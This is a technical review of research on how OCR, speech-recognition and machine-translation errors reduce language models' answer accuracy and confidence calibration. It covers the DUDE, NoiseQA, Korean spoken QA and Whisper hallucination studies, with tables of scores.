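The best-known document test that scores confidence is *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* (2023), or DUDE. It has 41,541 questions on about 5,000 documents dating from 1860 to 2022, some scanned and some created digitally. Besides answer accuracy, it reports ECE and AURC (lower is better for both). The answer score gives partial credit for small differences in spelling, so a single misread letter doesn't make an answer wrong. The table shows four of the models, of which only the three T5 models, not BERT-Large, had been trained on DUDE's questions.

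| Model | Maximum input | Answer score | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 512 tokens | 25.5 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| T5 base | 512 tokens | 37.4 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| T5 base | 8,192 tokens | 41.8 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| T5 large, with page layout | 8,192 tokens | 46.1 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Giving T5 base more of each document raised its answer score by 4.4 points but made both confidence measures worse. The same happened with a version of the model that also received page layout. So even on real documents, a change that improves accuracy can make confidence less useful, and we can't assume the two will get worse together on OCR text.

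DUDE doesn't show how OCR errors affect confidence, because it doesn't separate its results by OCR quality. The models it reports confidence scores for all had fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. It also tested ChatGPT and GPT-3 but gave no confidence figures for them. The closest substitute is a set of questions that the document can't answer, such as one about an empty table cell. ChatGPT scored 71 out of 100 on these, and 77 after seeing four examples. But these answers are missing from the document itself, so the scores don't show whether ChatGPT would notice that OCR had deleted an answer.

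A follow-up, *Where is this coming from?* (2025), used the confidence scores that DUDE collects from the models it tests. It rescored the models, giving credit for answers that came from the right part of the document. When this credit made up most of the score, models with higher scores tended to have lower ECE. Checking where an answer came from might therefore help in judging whether to trust the model's confidence in it, though the evidence is only a correlation across models.

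No published study seems to have compared ECE, AUROC or the rate of declined answers on raw and corrected OCR versions of the same text. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* measures the ECE of the OCR engines themselves, and *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) combines OCR scores with token probabilities to judge fields extracted from documents.

### What the accuracy results imply

Even without that comparison, the accuracy results give a rough idea of how overconfident a model could become. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expected answer 57.6% of the time from corrected French text and 46.1% from raw OCR text, a loss of 11.5 points. If its average confidence stayed the same, it would become 11.5 points more overconfident. The increase would be smaller if confidence fell and larger if it rose, as Qwen2.5-7B's did with misleading passages.

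The same figures imply that the model would miss about 424 of 1,000 French questions with corrected text and 539 with raw OCR. At least 115 answers would therefore change from right to wrong, and more if some changed the other way. Accuracy alone can't show whether the newly wrong answers have lower confidence than the answers that stayed right. If they do, a confidence threshold could catch many of them, but otherwise it would have to reject correct answers at about the same rate.

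MultiOCR-QA probably isn't the worst case. Its raw text comes from a collection published in 2019, before vision-language models were used for OCR, so many of its errors are probably visible. Confidence therefore seems likely to fall somewhat, although the "fence" answer shows that a model can repeat a visible error without comment. Newer OCR systems make fewer errors, but a larger share of them are plausible words, so results on the older text may not predict how confidence behaves on newer OCR output.

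MultiOCR-QA could provide the missing comparison with fairly little work. All six models have downloadable weights, so a researcher could rerun the questions on both versions of each text and record the token probabilities. People would need to check a sample of the answers, because the current scoring would count a correct answer with a copied misspelling as a confident mistake.

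## What do speech recognition errors do to answers and confidence?

Light background noise lowers a language model's score only slightly, but heavy noise can cut it by a third. Errors in names and numbers cause much of the loss. Nearly all studies of speech transcripts measured only accuracy. One medical test from 2026 measured answer confidence, and all three models it covered were worse calibrated on automatic transcripts.

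### Korean questions in rising noise

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi had a synthetic voice read aloud 1,500 Korean questions about text passages. They used each recording in a clean version and in seven versions with background noise, at signal-to-noise ratios from +20 to −10 decibels (dB). The speech is far louder than the noise at +20 dB, equally loud at 0 dB, and has a tenth of the noise's power at −10 dB. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the questions, and four language models answered them using the transcript and the original, error-free passage.

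The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which award partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the expected one.

| Model | Correct text | +20 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB | Share kept at −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 66.3 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 46.9 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 66.6 | 51.8 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 87.0 | 86.5 | 83.9 | 71.8 | 58.6 | 67% |
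| *Whisper's CER* | – | 3.5% | 6.9% | 25.8% | 49.8% | – |

At +20 dB, the models kept an average of about 99% of the score they got on correct text. That average fell to about 96% at +5 dB and 67% at −10 dB. The percentages were similar across models, even though their scores on correct text differed by as much as 21 points.

This pattern suggests that the transcripts had lost information. If noise makes a third of the questions impossible to recover from the transcript, every model loses about a third of its score, however good it is. If the models had failed because they were bad at reading damaged text, the stronger ones should have kept a clearly larger share of their scores. But SOLAR, which had the lowest score on correct text, kept the largest share at −10 dB.

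The argument isn't conclusive. Qwen2.5 32B kept more of its performance than the 7B version did, so size may help a little, and the four models tested might share a weakness that a leading model of late 2026 doesn't have.

Small errors can also lower accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B matched the expected answer exactly in 53.4% of the 1,206 cases where the transcript differed from the correct question by one character, compared with 72.9% on the correct text of all 1,500 questions. The wrong character may not explain the whole gap, because questions with rare words could be harder both to transcribe and to answer. About 88% of the one-character errors were in content words and the rest were in grammatical particles, where exact match was slightly higher (55.3% against 53.2%).

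In one example, "What was the calendar of the Qing dynasty?" became "What was the calendar of the first dynasty?" The new question is fluent, so this is a hidden error. The only clue to the mistake is the passage, which is about the Qing calendar, so a model answering from memory would have had no clue.

Jung and Choi also added a sentence to the prompt warning that the question might contain transcription errors and asking the model to infer the original intent. Averaged over the seven noise levels, the change in exact match ranged from −3.5 points (SOLAR) to +0.6 points (Qwen2.5 32B). The warning couldn't restore lost information, but it might usefully have made the models less confident, which the study didn't measure.

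In an earlier, less successful attempt at correction, He and Garner (*Can ChatGPT Detect Intent?*, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 to fix 1,000 faulty transcripts of spoken commands. The word error rate rose from 25.6% to 32.4%. Most sentences became more fluent but still contained errors, so the correction probably hid some errors that had been visible.

Jung and Choi also compared the cascade with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio-language model that takes the spoken question directly as input and is built on nearly the same language model as Qwen2.5 7B. Its exact match was 5.5 points higher on average under noise, but it was already 3.8 points higher on clean speech. It scored 76.1% on clean speech, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.9% when given the correct text. Transcription errors can't explain that difference, so the audio model must have been better at this test for some other reason. But at −10 dB its lead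 over the cascade grew to 9.9 points, which suggests that it used information missing from the transcript.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports contrary evidence. In its tests with matched language models, the audio models' advantages on clean speech reversed under noise, by up to 7.6% at 0 dB. The Korean result rests on one audio model and one synthetic voice, so it can't settle the question.

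### Names and numbers in commands and forms

Jung and Choi left out questions containing digits because the synthetic voice might have read them in more than one way, but voice assistants have to handle numbers. In *Spoken Function Calling*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could turn a request into a command that a program can run. To delete a reminder, for example, the model must choose the function "delete_reminder" and give the reminder's correct content and time.

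Qwen3-32B got 64.0% of the commands entirely right when given the correct text and 49.0% when given Whisper transcripts of synthetic speech, which had a word error rate of 13.7%. It chose the right function almost equally often (93.0% and 92.7%), but its score for the values it filled in fell from 84.4 to 76.0. Peng and colleagues identify misheard names and numbers as the main cause.

Accuracy also fell for two smaller models, from 62.8% to 47.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 20.9% to 15.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. All three models therefore kept about three-quarters of their accuracy, which matches the Korean pattern on a different task.

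Token probability seems unlikely to catch such mistakes, because the model only has to copy the misheard name from the transcript. Peng and colleagues compared token probabilities between two output formats, but not between correct text and transcripts.

Newer models have the same problem with human voices. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026), in *FormBharo*, recorded five Hindi-speaking women giving answers for a maternal health enrolment form. The recordings included background noise, different microphone distances and fast or slow speech. The table shows the percentage of form fields each model had right at the end of a simulated call, first with reference transcripts and then with the output of three commercial speech recognisers.

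| Model | Reference | Saaras v3 | Scribe v2 | Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.95 | 89.97 | 89.37 | 84.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.41 | 92.22 | 92.03 | 85.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.00 | 90.74 | 92.50 | 87.09 |

These models made almost no mistakes with the reference transcripts, so nearly all the errors in the other columns came from the speech recogniser. The form was harder than usual because Dalmia and colleagues deliberately chose names and districts with difficult spellings. Their system also checks values by rule, such as whether a phone number has ten digits, which catches a missing digit but not a wrong one. They measured accuracy, cost and speed, but not confidence.

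Word error rate (WER) was a poor guide to which recogniser to use. Nova-3 had the lowest WER of the five systems in the study, but its transcripts led to the worst forms in the table. When Dalmia and colleagues ignored differences that kept the meaning or the sound, Nova-3's error ranking dropped from best to second-worst. Pulikodan and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, found a smaller mismatch in read English. Wav2vec2 had a lower WER than Whisper-large (2.8% against 4.4%) but led to slightly more wrong answers (26.4% against 25.4%).

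Accuracy on the important words is a better predictor. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, accuracy on key names and codes correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks that cascades completed. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of those words right completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

Voice agents capture some kinds of words much less reliably than others. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) had voice agents take down details from callers. In a matched run with typed text, the agent passed all 200 tasks. With speech, agents captured phone numbers correctly in all three attempts 46.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for made-up names and 1.7% for medications. Reviewers attributed 81 failures to the agent and traced 42 of them to transcription. An agent can check a phone number against a fixed format, but without a list of drugs it can't easily tell that a plausible drug name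 is wrong. Checking each value during the call and asking again after an error raised success from 64% to 82% on tasks with several fields.

### Medical errors that word error rate misses

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two eye doctors to compare 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech with the correct versions and judge whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. About 40% of the transcripts came from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and the rest from mock GP appointments. The doctors judged that most of the errors would have made no difference. Word error rate (WER) was only weakly related to their ratings, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement.

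Two cases from the mock appointments show that a lower word error rate (WER) doesn't always mean a less serious error. A patient with shallow breathing was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, and replied "Not throat", adding that the lips did feel different. The recogniser wrote "not so", so the transcript no longer ruled out dangerous throat swelling. The doctors rated this error significant, although the WER was only 12%. Another patient, asked about nausea, said they had "been feeling fine". The transcript read "it's sitting fine", which gave a WER of 33% but didn't change the clinical meaning.

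Measures that compare meanings also failed on this pair. BERTScore gave the dangerous transcript 0.97 and the harmless one 0.89. On the full set, the best automatic measures reached correlations with an absolute value of about 0.4, which was better than WER but still unreliable.

Ellis and colleagues then tuned a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings matched the doctors' final ratings in 90% of 50 test cases. But they gave Gemini the correct transcript along with the faulty one, so the method is useful for testing a speech recogniser but not for warning a doctor during a live call, when no correct transcript exists. They also didn't test whether a model given only "not so" would be less confident about the patient's throat.

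Speech recognition errors can also make summaries worse in ways that are easy to miss. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), language models summarised medical conversations from human and automatic transcripts. BERTScore showed no significant difference between the two sets of summaries, but a language model grader scored those from automatic transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average. The grader's ratings of summaries from human transcripts had agreed well with those of human experts.

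### Text invented from silence and noise

A speech recogniser can also write sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in spring 2023, from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and from a control group. Whisper invented text in 187 recordings (1.4%), and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or made up a health condition. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

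Rates were far higher in later tests on recordings with no speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper-large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. It wrote something for every clip if stray punctuation is counted. For the same model, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from a 2025 study, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9%. The rate depends heavily on the sounds in the test and on what counts as text.

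Systems other than Whisper also produce text from recordings that contain only noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of files and FunASR for 29.3%.

When the audio contains no speech, a recogniser outputs text that is plausible as language, commonly phrases such as "thank you for watching".

How often this happens depends on how the audio is cut. Zolkepli searched for obvious failures, either long repetitions or words transcribed where a voice detector found no speech. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which draws on podcasts and YouTube but keeps only the stretches with speech. A company that tests its recogniser on neatly cut speech could therefore miss the problem.

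The available fixes all have costs or gaps:

- A voice detector can remove silent stretches before transcription, but *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that a widely used one, Silero, was only 61% accurate on a collection of everyday noises.
- Training on recordings without speech teaches the model to stay quiet, sometimes too well. One such version of Whisper wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of phrases that really were spoken, against 69.8% for Whisper-large-v3.
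- Zolkepli added recordings in which a synthetic voice says the commonly invented phrases, so that the model had to learn the difference. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

Invented text is a particular problem for answer confidence because it is often fluent and may concern something the speaker never mentioned. In one of Koenecke's recordings, a man said that his wife had made him a doctor's appointment, and Whisper added a remark about somebody's handicap. A model summarising that transcript could report a disability, with nothing in the text to show that the remark was invented. An invented "thank you for watching" in the middle of a medical appointment is out of place, so a model might ignore it. No published study seems to have measured how either kind of invented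 text affects answer confidence.

Koenecke and colleagues found the inventions by transcribing the same recordings twice, a few weeks apart. After one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added text about mixing softened butter in a bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. Repeated transcription can therefore reveal some inventions that repeated sampling from the language model can't. Invented stock phrases are harder to catch this way, because the recogniser may write the same one each time.

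The recogniser may also provide signs of transcription errors. Aparin and colleagues could largely separate invented text from real transcription using Whisper's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the sound. Whisper's token confidence is less reliable because it becomes too high in severe noise, as Huo and colleagues found.

### Answer confidence on manual and automatic transcripts

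Cuayáhuitl and Jang (2026), in *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues*, appear to have published the only direct comparison of answer confidence on correct and automatic transcripts. They recorded students acting as patients in medical consultations. Three language models read 5 to 17 turns of a conversation and chose the doctor's next sentence from 20 options, giving each a probability. The 19 wrong options were random sentences from other parts of the dataset. In the automatic transcripts, a form of Whisper transcribed the patient's turns, while the doctor's turns remained correct.

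Each cell shows the result for manual transcripts and then for automatic ones.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.2% → 50.5% | 0.112 → 0.145 | 0.51 → 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.7% → 56.0% | 0.132 → 0.253 | 0.63 → 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.2% → 74.7% | 0.054 → 0.115 | 0.69 → 0.67 |

ECE rose for all three models, but accuracy fell only for DeepSeek V3, which showed the clearest sign of harm. Its accuracy fell by 6.7 points and its ECE rose by 0.12, more than one would expect if its confidence had stayed the same. Its AUROC also dropped to near chance, so a confidence threshold would have been little use for finding its mistakes.

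Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret. Its ECE doubled while its accuracy rose, so underconfidence could explain some of the increase in ECE. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, where lower is better) hardly changed, from 0.189 to 0.192. GPT-5 mini became worse calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, with 1,062 in the manual version and 1,104 in the automatic one. Cuayáhuitl and Jang calculated ECE with 20 bins and give no margins of error, so small changes such as GPT-5 mini's are unreliable. The models were also poorly calibrated to begin with. On both kinds of transcript, the confidence ranges for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

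The task may also hide the errors that matter most. A model can usually tell which of 20 sentences belongs in a conversation about shoulder pain even if the transcript has the wrong drug or date. Cuayáhuitl and Jang didn't test questions about the drug or date, which would depend on the misheard word.

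## What does machine translation do to accuracy and confidence?

Language models usually answer less accurately from machine-translated text than from the original English. For languages the models handle poorly, though, translating the source text into English can make their answers much more accurate. No published study seems to have measured confidence on text machine-translated into English. Studies of confidence have mostly used test questions translated from English into other languages. In one such test of 25 models, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy.

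### Two directions of translation

In a cascade, a translation system turns a user's question, such as one typed in Tamil, into English before the model sees it. The model then works in English, usually its strongest language, and the main danger is a mistranslation.

Researchers more often translate in the other direction, giving the model a Tamil translation of a test written in English. The model may then fail because the translation is wrong or because it reads Tamil poorly, and its score alone doesn't show which. Results from such tests therefore can't simply be applied to the cascade.

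### Typed, spoken and translated questions in 2021

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of machine-translated, retyped and speech-transcribed questions. It started with 1,190 English questions about Wikipedia passages, which professional translators had already put into ten other languages. Google Translate turned those versions back into English. People also retyped the English questions and read them aloud for Google's speech recogniser. The passages stayed in the original English. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that mark the answer in a passage.

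| How the question reached the model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Retyped | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Translated from German | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| Read aloud and transcribed | 67.1 | 73.6 |

German was one of the easiest languages. On questions translated from Thai, BERT scored only 71.0, not far above its score on speech.

Ranking these sources by word error rate (WER) would have given the wrong order. The translated questions had a WER of 43%, compared with 31% for the spoken ones, because WER counts every rewording as an error. Changing "determined to do" to "decided to do" counts as a word error but does no harm. Part of the lower score for speech came from the recogniser leaving out punctuation. Adding a question mark to each transcript raised the score by 6.5 points.

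Ravichander and colleagues also examined 100 questions that BERT answered correctly in the original English but not after translation from Hindi. In 31%, the translated question required a different type of answer, and in 10%, the translation swapped the roles of the things mentioned. For example, "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became a question about which market had replaced it. Only 12% were ungrammatical or meaningless. Another 30% kept the right meaning, so BERT failed on them even though no information was lost, and a newer model would probably do better on these.

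Among 50 spoken questions that BERT failed in the same way, 28% of the transcripts were completely meaningless. Translation therefore seems to produce fewer visible errors than speech recognition, so confidence should be less useful for detecting translation errors. *NoiseQA* measured only accuracy, so it can't confirm this.

Retraining also helped less with translation errors than with speech errors. Retraining BERT on questions with artificial speech errors raised its score on real speech from 67.1 to 75.9, while retraining it on questions translated into German and back raised its score on the German set only from 80.0 to 80.8. Retraining can teach a model to cope with missing punctuation, but not to recover details that translation has changed, such as which market the user asked about.

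### When an English translation helps

A scanned page has to be converted to text before a text-only model can use it, but a Tamil question is already text, so the practical choice is whether to give the model the original or a translation.

Translating questions into English can raise accuracy considerably. *BYOL* (2026) tested this on Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. Accuracy rose by 14.6% for GPT-4o, 14.4% for GPT-4.1 and 11.5% for GPT-5, compared with giving the models the Inuktitut text. The gain for GPT-5 suggests that even a strong model benefits from translation when it was trained on little text in the original language.

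*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested how well models check claims against the correct evidence, either in the original language or machine-translated into English. The gains from translation varied widely.

| Model and language | Original language | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama, Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% |
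| Qwen, Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen, Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Llama scored 80% on English claims, so translation from Romanian closed only about half the gap. The paper attributes part of the remaining 29-point gap to simplification and lost context. That gap measures the accuracy lost through translation only if the English and Romanian claims were equally hard.

Even without a separate translation system, a model can introduce a hidden error by mistranslating the original text while working out an answer. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) examined models that reasoned in English about questions in other languages. In one maths problem, a man sent two letters to each of several people, but the model wrote in its English reasoning that he sent "two letters in total".

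### Confidence when English replaces the original

The closest evidence on confidence comes from Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*. They gave models multiple-choice questions in another language, in English, or in both together. The English text came from the tests rather than a translation system, so the results show what a perfect translation might do. The table gives accuracy and then ECE for Qwen3 4B, after they adjusted the model's probabilities using a fifth of the data.

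| Test and languages | Original | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension: Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 66.3%, 0.107 | 86.6%, 0.086 | 79.9%, 0.109 |
| Reading comprehension: Urdu, Yoruba | 46.0%, 0.094 | 85.4%, 0.065 | 81.7%, 0.093 |
| Knowledge and reasoning: Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 32.7%, 0.138 | 34.5%, 0.167 | 46.4%, 0.215 |
| Knowledge and reasoning: Urdu, Yoruba | 28.6%, 0.128 | 35.9%, 0.182 | 44.6%, 0.176 |

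English text improved accuracy on both reading comprehension and knowledge questions. It also improved calibration on reading comprehension, but worsened expected calibration error (ECE) on knowledge questions. Giving the model both the original and the English might help it notice a mistranslation. Compared with English alone, providing both raised accuracy on knowledge questions but lowered it on reading comprehension.

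Much of the apparent rise in ECE may come from the way it was measured. The English version of a question is the same whatever language it replaces, so the English results should barely depend on the language group. On the knowledge test, Qwen's accuracy with English text was similar in all three groups (34.5% to 36.3%), but its ECE ranged from 0.130 to 0.182.

Mitra and Agrawal also tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose results are harder to trust. Its accuracy on the English reading questions was 82% in one language group and 44% in another, and the paper's examples include blank answers.

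A real translation system would add errors that these tests leave out. If most of those errors are hidden, as the Hindi questions suggest, the model would probably become more overconfident. A researcher could test this by recording a newer model's confidence on the questions in *NoiseQA*, each of which comes in both original and machine-translated English.

### Confidence on questions translated out of English

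Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, ran the most detailed test of confidence in the opposite direction. They tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each option in a decision, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. Other software often acts on these probabilities without a person checking them. The models had 26 to 57 billion parameters and answered matched questions in English and 13 other languages.

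Average accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but average confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In English, the models were overconfident by 0.4 points on average. Overconfidence was higher than in English for 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

The table shows results for some of the languages. The first two columns give the change from English in percentage points. For the third, Du and colleagues set each model's threshold so that accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, then applied it unchanged to the other languages. The last column shows the coverage left when the threshold is reset to reach 95% accuracy in each language.

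| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy with the English threshold | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 62% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 67% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% | 72% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 80% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% | 79% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 73% |

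In Tamil, the share of wrong answers among those accepted doubled from 5% to 10%. The English threshold rejected a few more answers there, but not enough to prevent this increase.

Resetting the threshold restores the accuracy but lowers coverage. Average coverage at 95% accuracy was 85% in English and 73% in the other languages. The models had to reject more correct answers because their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well. AUROC fell from 0.889 in English to 0.867 on average, and from 0.895 to 0.853 in Tamil. Resetting also requires questions with known answers in each language. Thresholds set on 50 such questions gave 93.7% accuracy on the rest, and thresholds set on 200 gave 94.7%.

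How far accuracy and confidence fell depended on the task. When a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 9.8 points and confidence by 4.0. On toxic language, they fell by 6.1 and 1.3 points. On maths problems, both fell by 1.3 points, and identifying the topic of a text was almost as easy as in English. A mistranslated word can easily change what follows from a text but rarely changes its topic.

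Before training as a decision model, Gemma 4 was 2.8 points less accurate outside English than in English, and slightly more confident. After training on data in 14 languages, including English, the accuracy gap was about the same, but its extra overconfidence outside English fell from 3.0 points to 1.1.

A single threshold can also treat languages unequally. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, had small models answer questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and sent the least confident answers to a larger model. When they ranked answers from all four languages together, the share sent to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Sending the same share from each language removed this difference with little loss of overall accuracy.

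### Is the translation or the language to blame?

Some of the loss in Du's test comes from models' weak knowledge of the language. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points in Tamil, while the 13 built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. They all read the same Tamil text, so translation errors alone can't explain the 11-point difference.

Du and colleagues then split the questions by who had translated them. Changes are again in percentage points from English.

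| Source of the translation | Share of questions | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | −4.1 | −2.2 |
| Machine translation by the test's authors | 15% | −5.3 | −2.4 |
| Language model, used by Du and colleagues | 21% | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The three groups contain different tasks and languages, so a difference between rows could come from the task, the language or the translation. This could explain why the language model appears to have translated almost perfectly and people appear to have done worse. Du and colleagues used a language model mainly to fill gaps in existing tests. One test they translated, on when a model should call a tool, showed little loss in any language. The test authors' translations included questions about harmful requests, which showed larger losses.

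To separate these causes, they gave all 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by the language model. The questions came from XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and Belebele, which tests reading comprehension.

| Test | English | Human translation | Language-model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
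| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Accuracy was higher with the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. The questions, languages and models were the same, so the difference must come from how each question was translated. It accounts for about three-quarters of the loss on Belebele and three-fifths of the loss on XNLI.

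This comparison also isolates the effect of translation on confidence. Du and colleagues' figures imply that switching to the easier translation raised average confidence by about 2 points and accuracy by about 4 on Belebele, and by about 4 and 6 points on XNLI. Confidence therefore changed less than accuracy, as it also did between languages. On XNLI the models were overconfident by 3.6 points with human translations and by 1.4 with the language model's.

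A higher score doesn't prove that a translation is more faithful. Du and colleagues think the language model may have stayed closer to the English wording, which is easier for these models than the phrasing a person would choose. Translation can also reveal the correct option through a word's grammatical gender, as it did in questions described in *Recovered in Translation* (2026).

Other evidence also indicates that machine translation is often good enough for testing. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers school-test questions in 43 languages, neither of two models scored lower on machine translations than on human ones. But average scores can hide a small number of harmful errors.

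In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) looked for translation errors in tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with translation errors, after adjusting for whether the model could answer the English version and for faults in the English itself. If a tenth of the questions contained such errors, the overall score would fall by less than a point.

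Many of these errors would be hard to notice without the English original. The French translation of a moral question rendered "wrong" as "faux", which means factually false. A Danish translation turned a shorter stopping distance into a shorter stopping time, and a Slovene one changed feet to metres without changing the numbers. Models answered these questions correctly in English but incorrectly in translation. Thellmann and colleagues didn't measure confidence.

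These tests don't establish how a cascade would perform for a real Tamil speaker. The translations in Du's control began as English text, and the language model could stay close to that text. A question someone wrote in Tamil has no English original, so it may be harder to translate than the tests suggest.

### Why confidence is worse in some languages

Calibration can also fail when the translation is good. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) found that good calibration in English didn't carry over to other languages, especially those most unlike English. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that people had translated from English.

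On a knowledge test in 15 languages, Llama 3's ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in the others. Its AUROC was 0.80 in English and 0.64 elsewhere. AUROC was lower outside English for all eight models, and ECE was worse for seven.

Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, and across all the languages its confidence averaged 36% while 43% of its answers were right. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident, averaging 77% confidence with 49% of its answers right. Lowering confidence for every non-English question would therefore improve Aya's calibration but worsen Llama 3's.

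A low ECE can also mislead. In Yoruba, Llama 3 had an ECE of only 0.082 but answered just 27% of four-option questions correctly, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Its AUROC was 0.58, so its confidence was of little use for finding mistakes.

The type of question matters too. Llama 3 tended to be underconfident on the multiple-choice test, but it must have been strongly overconfident on Bengali maths problems without answer options. It got 18% of those problems right and had an ECE of 0.66 by one measure of token confidence, and underconfidence could account for at most 0.18 of that 0.66.

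Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 in this version of Llama 3, and normally takes its probabilities from the last. The researchers calculated how much probability each earlier layer gave to the final answer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse, perhaps because training on mostly English text had shaped the final layers.

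For each language, they then averaged the layers that were better calibrated than the final layer. This lowered Llama 3's average ECE from 0.224 to 0.060 on a separate set of questions. The method needs some questions with known answers in each language and access to the model's internal activations, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't usually provide.

Some internal signs of a wrong answer seem to be shared by several languages. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a simple program to predict from Qwen3 8B's activations whether the model's answers to French questions were right. The program relied mostly on the middle layers. Its AUROC was 0.82 in French and also 0.82 in Spanish, which it had not been trained on, but 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English.

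## Can the upstream system's own confidence be trusted?

Users can only partly trust the upstream system's confidence. Most systems give wrong words lower scores on average, so the scores help a user decide what to check first. But a score of 90% often doesn't mean that nine in ten such words are right, and in ordinary speech transcripts a threshold on the scores catches only about half of the errors. The scores also don't cover words that the system left out.

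### Where the scores come from

Older speech recognisers kept many candidate transcripts in a network called a lattice. A word's score, called its posterior, was the total probability of all the paths that contained the word at a given moment in the audio. If two paths with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 both had "fired", and a third with 0.3 had "fined", then "fired" scored 0.7.

Whisper and other end-to-end recognisers have no lattice. For each token, Whisper computes a raw score s for each of its roughly 52,000 vocabulary entries, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

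p(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

A speech recognizer's confidence in a token is the probability it assigns to that token given the sound and the text so far. After an early mistake, later tokens can get high probabilities because they fit the mistake.

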